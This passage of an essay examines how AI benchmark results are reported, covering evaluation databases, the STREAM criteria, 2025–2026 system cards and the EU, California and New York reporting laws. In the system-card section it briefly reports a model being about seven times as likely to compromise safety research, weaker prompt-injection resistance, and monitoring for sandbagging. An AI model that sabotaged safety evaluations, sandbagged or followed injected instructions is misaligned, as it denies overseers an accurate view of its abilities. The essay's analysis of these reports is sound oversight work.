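Reuel and colleagues took the scores from a public database. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) explains that contributors fill the database by converting log files from testing software and by copying scores from leaderboards and papers. To make contributing easy, the database requires few fields and accepts incomplete records. If a setting is missing, the evaluator may still have published it, for example in an appendix that the contributor skipped.

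Large sources also dominate the count. Reuel and colleagues found no temperature for 93.9% of results. When Batzner and colleagues gave each of the database's 31 reporting formats equal weight, the average share without a temperature was 77%. The difference was larger for the inference platform, the service that ran the model, which was unknown or absent in 98% of all rows but in an average of 73% with equal weighting. A few big leaderboards that publish bare scores could account for much of this. Surveys of psychology journals had a similar problem because some counted articles and others counted tests.

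The database also has a field for the number of samples behind an uncertainty estimate. Contributors had filled it in for 30% of rows on the equal-weight count. This is the database's closest measure of how often the statistics themselves are reported, but it also depends on what contributors chose to copy.

No agent test result included the evaluation plan or the limits. Evaluators publish time limits for some agent benchmarks, so a complete absence across so many sources is probably due to how the import programs work.

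A similar weakness affects Reuel and colleagues' conclusion that the gap is more severe when developers report on their own models. Outsiders often use standard testing software, whose logs can record the settings automatically, while many developers' scores probably entered the database as numbers from a published table. The 0.0% still means that, for these 180 pairs, nobody had put any of the developers' basic settings into a form that a program could collect. Developers could change that by releasing their logs.

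The completeness figure depends even more on how the tool works. Its median is 10.7%, or three of 28 fields. Most of the 28 fields come from documentation cards that a language model writes from papers and dataset pages, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, the 64 with a card were 93% complete and the rest were 11% complete. If the tool produced similar cards for another 150 benchmarks, the median could rise from 11% to around 90% even if no benchmark's creators documented anything new.

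### How often anyone else reports the same score

The 98.2% with one reporting party have no scores from another party for comparison. But the figure may overstate the lack of independent checking, because a "party" in the formula for disagreements is a kind of reporter, such as the developer or an outsider, so two independent organisations would count as one. This makes a large difference for MMLU-Pro, a popular test of general knowledge and reasoning. Two or more organisations had reported scores for 41% of the models, but only 3% had scores from both the developer and an outsider.

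Developers were the only source 15.1% of the time for agent benchmarks and 0.8% of the time for safety benchmarks. The low safety figure may not be reassuring, because a public database is likely to miss the private tests that developers write for themselves.

Of 181 groups of comparable scores reported by several organisations, about half contained scores that differed by more than 5% of the scale. Chance could explain some of these differences, since two answers are enough to cross that threshold on a 30-question test. But GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, which is too wide a gap for chance to explain. Batzner and colleagues describe an older case in which LLaMA 65B, a Meta model, scored either 63.7 or 48.8 on the same knowledge test, depending on the program used to run the test.

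Some apparent disagreements may arise because the tool matches names incorrectly. It has to match "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" to the same model, and it does the same for metrics and benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues checked a random sample of 200 names of each type by hand and report that the tool was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. With an error rate above 20% for benchmarks, the tool could easily count one benchmark as two or two as one.

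Those percentages also fail the GRIM test. With 200 names, each marked right or wrong, the accuracy must be a multiple of 0.5%, so none of the three is possible. Reuel and colleagues may have left some names out of the calculation. Elsewhere, they give the number of benchmarks as 555 before removing duplicates and 635 afterwards, and the number of interviews as 10 in some places and 12 in others. The database was growing while they wrote, which may explain the benchmark counts. None of this affects the main findings much, but it shows that researchers who study reporting also make reporting errors.

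Item-level results can reveal why two average scores differ, which the averages alone do not show. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation project at Stanford, and compared the results question by question with the official ones. On one reasoning test, the official records for one family of models contained empty answers, which had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. On another test, the two runs had used different questions because a software change had reordered the rows. On a test of factual recall, about 92% of the scores matched, roughly what random variation in the answers would produce.

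### STREAM and the model reports of 2025

Reuel and colleagues list 15 earlier tools and formats for documenting or running evaluations. The list includes Audit Cards, a format for describing an evaluation's context, and EvalCards, a proposed format for reporting results that is separate from the similarly named Evaluation Cards. Both specify what evaluators should write down, but neither collects actual test results. Reuel and colleagues say most such formats have remained proposals, partly because filling them in duplicates work that developers already do for their model cards.

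STREAM, published in August 2025, lists 28 criteria, in six groups, for how AI developers should report benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It draws on consultations with experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

| Group | Examples of what a report should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The danger the test relates to, results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, an example question |
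| Construction and grading | Number and type of questions, how the grading worked, agreement between graders |
| Elicitation | Exact model version, active safeguards, how testers tried to get the model's best performance |
| Performance | Average or maximum score, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Human scores and who the humans were, or why there is no human comparison |
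| Interpretation | Overall conclusion, evidence that would have changed it, time to study the results before release |

STREAM covers the number of questions, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty, so it comes closer to the list for a complete benchmark result than the basic check in Evaluation Cards does. It also distinguishes minimum reporting, which earns partial credit, from full reporting. A developer that withholds a detail for security reasons can still meet the criterion by having an outside party vouch for what it did.

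In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti compared STREAM with the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three developers had used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures, but they reported it differently.

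| | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled confidence interval for the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Human expert score for the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Criteria at least partly met | 11 of 20 for one test, 8 of 22 for another | At most 11 of 23 for any test | At most 5 of 19 for any test |

The denominators vary because some criteria are alternatives. For instance, a report on a test with human graders doesn't have to describe an AI grader.

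For 16 of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, at least one report met the criterion partly or fully, and for 8 of those, at least one met it fully. A developer could therefore have improved its report a good deal by copying its competitors' reporting practices. Some of the missing details, such as the number of questions or the scores of human experts, were already in the papers that introduced the benchmarks.

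No report met the other seven criteria. Most notably, none included an example test question, a full account of how testers had tried to get the best performance, or concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion about the model's abilities. Developers may have left out some of this because a detailed example could help an attacker and a published question could end up in training data. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single question with the sensitive parts blacked out. If a company wants to keep its testing methods secret, they suggest that it show the details to an independent party who can publicly confirm that the testers followed good practice.

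Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro shows why such omissions matter. It compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so a reader could tell that it had improved but not whether it was good. Reed and colleagues added published scores of human experts for the six tests in Google's chart. The model beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. They note that even this comparison is flawed, because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model.

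OpenAI's report has a similar problem with test versions. On a version of the virology test with one correct option per question, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later tested both models on its recommended version, which requires picking every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which version it used but did not explain that the easier one might hide a difference between strong models. Confidence intervals around the 59% scores would not have revealed this.

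Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. Reporting the number of questions is useful because readers can calculate that a model scoring 60% would have a standard error of about 8.5 points. But without a sample question, they can't tell whether the test requires facts found in any textbook or planning that an attacker would find hard.

The developers published all three reports before STREAM existed, so these results don't measure compliance with it. Reed and colleagues chose the three because they were among the most detailed, and some companies had published no report for their main models. The average developer would presumably have done worse.

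The scoring also involved judgement. Two analysts assessed most of the tests separately and then settled disagreements with the third author, but only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three had helped write STREAM, which may have made them stricter than an outsider or better at applying it. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finishing them, which was not done for the statcheck reports on PubPeer.

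### System cards in 2026

The STREAM comparison covers spring 2025, and the same companies have since released many models. Reed and colleagues already had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and a list of corrections two days later. Figures in three sections had named the wrong model, and the text had misdescribed one of the charts. The card had also listed "max effort" instead of "high effort" as the setting for the model's best result on Vending-Bench, a test in which the model runs a simulated business.

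Most of these are the kind of error statcheck finds in psychology articles, and a careful reader could have caught some of them before publication. The wrong effort setting is more serious for anyone repeating the test, because a rerun at the stated setting would probably give a lower score. Publishing the corrections is much better than making them silently. Corrections also mean that an auditor has to record which version of a card a number came from.

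*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Researchers at Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety examined the documents without testing the models. One of their main findings is that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing programs and private scoring methods, and others need very large amounts of computing power or settings that customers can't select.

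Even if a developer described its internal testing program in full, nobody else could run it, which is a different problem from leaving out the temperature setting. The models were also unavailable when Simula published its summary, because Anthropic had shut them down for all users to comply with a US export-control directive. A complete list of settings would therefore not have allowed a rerun. Item-level results and the models' answers would still have let outsiders check the scoring.

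Simula found similar practices at the other companies. Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google on how its models compared with competitors' and on contamination, meaning test questions in the training data. But it had stopped disclosing some details about contamination that its earlier cards included. Voluntary reporting can become less complete over time, and readers may not notice a missing item unless they compare one card with the last.

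The sharpest criticism is about what the card emphasises. It describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research, meaning to work against attempts to evaluate its behaviour. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking prompt injection, in which hidden instructions change what a model has been asked to do. Simula's researchers write that the card reports these setbacks "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". They call this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows, and they found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

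A list of required statistics would not have changed that headline, since the information was in the card, but it would have helped readers judge the setbacks. "Seven times as likely" could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%, so readers also need both rates and the number of tests behind each. A rule for model cards could require the summary to include every safety result that is clearly worse than the previous model's.

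Developers' figures from monitoring need similar context. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 reports that some unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and that monitoring found no sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A zero is more reassuring if the monitors examined many completions and would reliably have noticed sandbagging. If they had examined 1,000 at random and never missed a case, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, while with a million the limit would be 0.0003%.

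OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has its own change log and separates the tests that OpenAI used to assess whether a model had reached a given level of danger from "additional informational assessments". For biology, it has separate sections for the "High" and "Critical" tests. These divisions make it easier to see which results OpenAI based its decision on. This only partly addresses a weakness that Reed and colleagues found in 2025, because readers also need to know which scores would have led to a different decision.

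Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also from November, includes a report on the models' capabilities by METR, an independent evaluator, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Independent evaluations like this one and the UK institute's tests in the June card may not appear in a database that collects benchmark scores, so the 98.2% may overstate the shortage of independent reporting for the best-known models.

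Developers also report achievements other than benchmark scores. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), says that the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Confidence intervals make little sense for one-off achievements like these. The useful details would be how many similar problems the models attempted and how much help they had, but a rule limited to benchmarks would not require them.

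Neither Evaluation Cards nor the STREAM comparison provides a reporting rate for the cards of late 2026. To measure it, an auditor would have to list every score in each developer's newest card, including those in charts and appendices, and record whether each comes with the number of questions, the number of runs and an interval. Auditing three companies' cards would take much less work than the main statcheck audit, which covered 30,717 articles. It would be worth doing before any rule takes effect, because several studies of new rules in psychology are hard to interpret without a good measurement of what authors were already reporting.

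### Conference papers

Academic researchers also publish many benchmark results, mostly at conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, makes authors complete a checklist that includes a question on whether they report error bars or similar information about statistical significance. The checklist resembles the tick boxes at Psychological Science, but authors may answer "no" if they explain why, for instance because repeating an experiment would cost too much.

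A "yes" on such a form is weak evidence by itself, since the error bars may cover only the variation between runs. The form may also fail to change what authors do, as happened in psychology, where data statements did not make authors more likely to share their data. The NeurIPS answers are easy to check, though, because they are published with the paper and anyone can compare a sample of them with the results.

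In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 studies that compared AI with human baselines and concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably. Such a comparison depends heavily on who the people were, how many took part and whether they had the same questions, time and tools as the model. A paper can report a margin of error for the model's score without making clear whether "better than humans" means better than experts or better than the people who were easiest to recruit.

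## Legal reporting duties and the case for mandatory statistics

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require large AI developers to report on their evaluations. None of these laws explicitly requires a report to include a standard error, a confidence interval or the number of questions. The laws differ in how much the public gets to see.

| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
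|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Fines and inspections possible since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What the public sees | A summary of the model report, where this helps to assess or reduce serious risks | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk and their results | The same summaries |
| What only a regulator sees | The full model report and, on request, further documentation | Summaries of the risk from using models inside the company | The same kind of summaries |
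| Statistics a report must contain | None named, though the code mentions significance and power as examples | None named | None named |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### The European Union

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, to document how they tested a model and "the results of its evaluation". They must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but they don't have to publish it.

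Developers have more duties if a model could cause serious harm on a large scale, which EU law calls systemic risk. The act presumes this risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. For models with systemic risk, *Annex XI* requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results, including criteria, metrics (such as the share of right answers) and the method for identifying limitations. A careful developer would describe the uncertainty in its results here too, but the annex doesn't require it.

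The Commission has also published a code of practice that developers can sign and follow to comply with the act. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory sends the AI Office a model report with all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk. The report has to explain how the developer ran and scored the tests, and how the scores compare with those of humans and other versions of the model. It also has to state the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for releasing the model would no longer hold. None of the three model reports in the 2025 STREAM comparison gave concrete conditions.

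Signatories must run their evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour". According to the chapter's glossary, they may show this by using large enough samples or by "measuring statistical significance and statistical power". This is the closest any of the three regimes comes to naming a statistic, but these are only examples, and they are less useful to readers than a confidence interval for the difference between two models.

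The model report must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to show what kind of test it was, but too few to check the grading. In the earlier example of a 198-question test, an AI grader wrongly accepted 8 answers. Five random samples would include at least one of those 8 about 19% of the time, and raising that to 95% would take 60 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, so it could check the grading if it had the staff.

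A developer can skip the outside evaluation and the public summary if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". The chapter sets no minimum number of questions. Suppose the old model can answer 50% of all questions of a given type and the new one 55%. On a test with 100 of these questions, the new model would score no higher than the old one about a quarter of the time, if the two models' answers are unrelated. With 1,000 questions, that would happen about 1% of the time. Developers must leave a safety margin for measurement error, and the new model is less likely to score misleadingly low on several benchmarks at once. But the AI Office can't judge whether the margin is wide enough unless it knows how many questions there were.

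The public gets much less. Signatories have to publish a summary only as far as it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary can be limited to high-level descriptions and leave out sensitive commercial information, so a company could comply with the code without publishing any scores.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers of increasing force, starting with demands for documents. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for inspecting a model. The Commission, or independent experts it appoints, can ask for access to the model's weights and source code. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging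 of the inspectors' activity, so that the company doesn't learn their test questions.

According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, developers risk a fine if they supply incomplete or misleading information, whether intentionally or through negligence. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out that they also risk one simply by refusing a request. If the AI Office asked for the standard errors behind a safety evaluation, a developer would therefore probably have to supply them, even though no rule required them in the report. The Commission could use this power to collect statistics now, without a new law, but only for its own use.

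The powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered. According to The Next Web, these companies include OpenAI and Anthropic. The powers are only a few months old, and the legal texts do not specify how much statistical detail the AI Office will expect in a model report.

### California and New York

*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its reporting duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In the law's opening findings, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the duties themselves are much looser. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, which it can do in a model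 card. The law encourages but does not require developers to match industry best practice in these disclosures.

A catastrophic risk here means the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon. This duty does not cover most benchmarks of maths, coding or general knowledge, although developers use them to advertise their models.

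SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban might cover a wrong score on a test of biological weapons knowledge, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If most errors in model cards are honest mistakes, as they probably are in psychology articles, the ban would apply to few of them.

Every three months, large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. In published documents, developers can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years.

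Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists a section on independent audits in the August 2025 version, but the enacted law has no such section. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and lightened the reporting requirements for developers below the revenue threshold. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold and 0.002% for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

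New York's law is now almost a copy of California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law, unlike earlier drafts, does not require third-party audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use or host models built by others have no duties under the law.

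The main difference is who receives the reports. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, assigns this role to a dedicated office within the Department of Financial Services, whose running costs large developers pay. The act also has a section on rulemaking. If that authority is broad enough, the office could specify what a summary of results must contain, including the number of questions and a margin of error, without new legislation.

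### Undisclosed changes to safety frameworks

In both states, a developer's reporting duties depend on a safety framework that it writes itself. The framework describes how the developer will decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, and the public summaries cover the assessments made under it. A developer that drops a test from its framework may no longer have to report the result. Both laws allow such changes, but if a change is material, the developer must publish the revised framework with a justification within 30 days.

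In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how many of these changes a reader could learn about from the developer's own account, such as a changelog or blog post. He collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. He counted a change as material if it altered, for instance, a commitment's scope, its threshold or what the developer must do when a model crosses that threshold.

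For eight of the pairs, the developer had published an account of the revision. These revisions contained 392 material changes.

| How the developer's account treated the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified it and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Mentioned the commitment or its type, but not what changed | 134 | 34% |
| Did not mention it | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's headline 64% combines the last two rows. The 30% is the safer figure for changes a reader would miss altogether. Either way, the accounts left out important details. Google DeepMind had set one of its thresholds at research progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version mentions only "historical rates", although the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". Without the number, outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

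Developers were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Counting partial mentions as undisclosed, they failed to disclose 70% of the weakenings (130 of 187) and 52% of the strengthenings (28 of 54). Zhu reports p = .022 for this difference, but his test treats all changes as independent when many come from the same revision. Treating related benchmark questions as independent creates the same problem. If each revision counts once, seven of eight show the pattern. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

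He also found that 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The share falls to 48% when the 173 new commitments are included, so the study does not show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the first round of coding. Zhu reviewed a large part of it and had other Claude models repeat some of the work, but no other person coded the changes independently. The models' codes often differed from his on whether a change was fully or only partly announced. They matched his much better on whether the account mentioned the change at all, which is another reason to prefer the 30% figure.

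The disclosure rate did not improve after California's law took effect, though the eight revisions are too few to judge the law's influence. Zhu argues that developers should have to list every material change and its direction rather than justify the revision, because a company can explain in general terms why it revised its framework without listing what it changed. Developers could do this with a redline, a copy that marks every edit, though it would not show which edits matter. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions but not for the largest, which contained 86 material changes.

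A rule for model cards could use this idea by requiring developers to list every benchmark they reported for the previous model but not for the new one, and any change in how they ran the others. Readers now have to compare two long documents to find these omissions and changes.

### The case for a mandate

The simplest argument for mandatory statistics is comparability, since bare scores don't show whether two developers ran a benchmark in the same way. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, mention that OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic. The change probably improved the test, but the new scores could no longer be compared with the published ones. A common list of reporting requirements would let readers see such differences, even though it wouldn't make developers run tests the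 same way.

Complete numbers also let others find mistakes early. McCaslin and colleagues point out that AI companies often test models under intense time pressure before a commercial release, which makes errors more likely. As in psychology, requiring the numbers probably won't prevent these errors, but a checking program could then catch some of them before release. Timing may matter more for AI than for psychology, because a company can decide to release a model within days of the tests and can't recall a model whose weights are public.

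A mandate would also leave less room for selective reporting. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier work which found that companies had tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks and compared their models with outdated scores from competitors. If developers had to report how many variants they tried and who ran the competitor's model, readers could discount such results. McCaslin and colleagues also mention companies that hid or manipulated safety data, such as Volkswagen with its diesel emissions and Merck with the painkiller Vioxx. Those cases show the risk of relying on a company's own tests, but they're weak evidence for a reporting standard, because a company willing to falsify its data can also falsify a standard error.

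Voluntary reporting might achieve some of this, since developers already publish long model cards. But developers with the least flattering results have the least reason to volunteer details. Publishing wide margins of error also puts a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors publish none. A rule that applies to everyone would remove that disadvantage.

### Objections to mandatory statistics

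The most serious objection is that detailed reports could help people misuse a model. An attacker might learn something from a sample question about making a virus more dangerous, and a high score might show them which model to use. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which then publishes a statement confirming what it has seen. This seems workable, as Reed and colleagues note that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with such organisations. Outsiders would still have to trust the institute, and they couldn't recompute anything. But the objection hardly applies to the basic statistics. A standard error doesn't help anyone build a weapon, and a list of which numbered questions the model got right or wrong reveals little if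 the questions stay secret.

Lawmakers can put only the reporting duty in the law and leave the list of required items to a body that updates it. This would address the worry that evaluation methods change too quickly to write into law. A statute from 2023 might have required details about multiple-choice tests and missed the time limits and tools that matter for agents. McCaslin and colleagues call their own list "version 1" because methods change. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter recommended reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. California's Department of Technology must review each year which models and developers the law should cover, but it isn't required to review what reports should contain. The basic items also change more slowly than the benchmarks, because any test with questions or tasks has a number of them and any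 score based on a sample has some uncertainty.

Whoever controls an updatable list can also weaken it, so the list would need a public record of changes like the one Zhu proposes for safety frameworks.

Developers may also fill in the forms without improving their evaluations. There is good reason to expect this, since psychology authors added data availability statements without sharing more data, and printed confidence intervals that they then ignored. *STREAM* covers only the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. A mandate can reduce the problem by requiring checkable facts, such as the number of right answers, instead of assurances that the developer followed good practice. But it can't make anyone design a better test, so supporters should promise reports that are easier to check, not safer models.

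A related complaint is that paperwork takes time away from safety work. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission on a draft of the EU code, argued that six-monthly reports would divert researchers "towards producing redundant documentation". The final code kept six-monthly updates for a company's most capable models but made exceptions, for example if the model hasn't changed or a better one will replace it within a month. The complaint is reasonable for long narrative reports but much weaker for statistics that testing software could calculate from results the developer already has.

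The cost could still be a problem for small companies. All three regimes have provisions meant to protect them, with a $500 million threshold in the US laws and simpler ways to comply in the EU code. But the number of companies affected may grow. The EU chapter's lead drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would fall under it, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. Calculating a margin of error costs almost nothing, while running a benchmark ten times costs ten times as much as running it once. Rules should therefore require developers to report how many runs they did, but not set a minimum. A small company that did fewer runs would then publish wider intervals, which would accurately reflect its greater uncertainty.

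A margin of error might make a bad test look more credible. "85% ± 2" sounds more scientific than "85%", even if the benchmark's questions were in the training data. This is a real danger, especially for very large benchmarks, where the interval is narrow however poor the questions are. On most tests, though, a margin of error makes the score look less certain than the number alone does. A rule could also require a short statement beside each score on what the test leaves out. The EU code similarly requires external validity, meaning that a result has to be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. One way developers can show this is by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world.

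Finally, a standard for reported tests can't reveal the unreported ones. A developer could run 20 safety tests and publish the 12 with the best results, each with a correctly reported confidence interval. This objection holds for any rule that covers only published scores, which is why JARS asks authors to report all tests and disclose omitted measures. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to send the AI Office all evaluation results relevant to systemic risks. But the developer decides which results are relevant and which runs were only trials. A stronger rule would make developers register their main safety tests before running them, so a missing result would be obvious. An auditor could also compare the list of reported tests with the company's computing records.

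### Who could refuse a deficient report

Journal editors can require statistics because authors need their approval to publish in the journal. AI developers can publish model cards without such approval, so anyone seeking to reject a model card for missing statistics would need some other power over the developer.

| Who could refuse | When they see the report | What they can do | Main weakness |
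|---|---|---|---|
| Journal editor | Before publication | Hold the paper back | Many editors don't insist |
| The developer's own reviewers | Before release | Delay the card or the model | They work for the company that wants to release it |
| EU AI Office | At release or up to 15 working days later | Demand information, fine the developer, restrict the model | The model is usually already in use |
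| Attorney General of California or New York | After publication | Sue for a penalty | The law names no statistics that could be missing |
| Outside auditor | Before or after release, depending on the contract | Decline to confirm the results | The developer may choose and pay the auditor |
| Large buyer or insurer | Before signing a contract | Take its business elsewhere | It may need the model more than the statistics |

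The AI Office's power comes closest to a journal editor's, but the office can't count on seeing evaluation results before a model is released. Signatories must give it the model report by the time they release the model. They can deliver it up to 15 working days later if the office believes they are acting in good faith and they send an interim report straight away. The interim report has to justify the release, but doesn't have to include the evaluation results. The Commission can keep a model off the market before finishing an investigation only if a risk such as serious damage to health makes the case urgent, so it couldn't do this over a missing confidence interval.

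Regulators also need staff to read the reports. The EU chapter's lead drafters, in their statement on the code, asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and worried that existing staff constantly faced urgent deadlines. Several psychology journals with strict-sounding rules published papers that broke them, so a legal power to refuse does not guarantee that regulators will use it.

Auditors could look more closely. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publication alone can't establish trust, because many details are legitimately confidential and need expert judgement. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and might benefit from more auditing, but they acknowledge that companies could shop around for a lenient auditor, or that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise". They suggest standard contract terms,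 disclosure of financial ties and a body that supervises the auditors.

Buyers can demand statistical reporting without a new law. A health service could refuse to consider any model without a complete table of results, just as it might demand test data for a medical device. Brundage and colleagues recommend building audit requirements into government purchasing, with the strictest ones for areas such as health and defence. Insurers could make similar demands. Such demands would work best where several models are good enough for the job. An ordinary subscriber has no such influence.

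### Four ways to design the duty

A voluntary template would be the easiest option. *STREAM* includes a three-page form that developers could use immediately, without first settling legal definitions. Companies that already report carefully would probably adopt it, and their experience would help show which items are useful. Most other companies would probably ignore it, as psychologists mostly ignored the Psychonomic Society's guidelines.

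Under a comply-or-explain rule, developers would have to fill in every item or give a reason for leaving it out. A company that ran a test only once because each run cost $100,000 could say so. This is fairer than a flat requirement, and readers could tell a deliberate omission from a forgotten one. The EU code already treats outside evaluation this way. A signatory that had no independent evaluator must justify this in its model report, for instance by showing that it searched and found nobody qualified. The weakness is that someone has to judge the explanations, because reporting would become voluntary again if "commercially sensitive" were always accepted.

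Machine-readable filing would automate some of the checking. Developers would submit a table with one row per score and fixed columns for the benchmark, the number of questions, runs and correct answers, and the standard error. A program could reject an incomplete or impossible row before the developer publishes the card. It could also compare filings and flag a benchmark that has disappeared since the developer's last model, or a score reported for a competitor's model that doesn't match the competitor's own filing.

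For this to work, every benchmark version would need its own code, since matching benchmarks by name caused many errors in the EvalEval Coalition's database. The rule must also cover scores in launch announcements and charts, or developers could leave awkward numbers out of the table and advertise them elsewhere. Like statcheck, the program would pass invented numbers if they were consistent with each other.

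An outside auditor with access to item-level results could catch some of those by recalculating scores from the individual answers, checking a sample of the marking and looking for tests the developer ran but didn't report. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend the next level, with more access to non-public information, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The two highest levels, including one that could rule out significant deception by the company, are not yet feasible.

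Audits are the most expensive of the four options, but auditors don't have to check everything. If 4 of the 40 scores in a model card were wrong, an auditor who recalculated 10 scores chosen at random would have a 70% chance of finding at least one error. With well-organised files, recalculating a benchmark score might take less than the two to four hours that a simple psychology result took. The developer must not know in advance which scores the auditor will pick, or it could check those carefully and neglect the rest.
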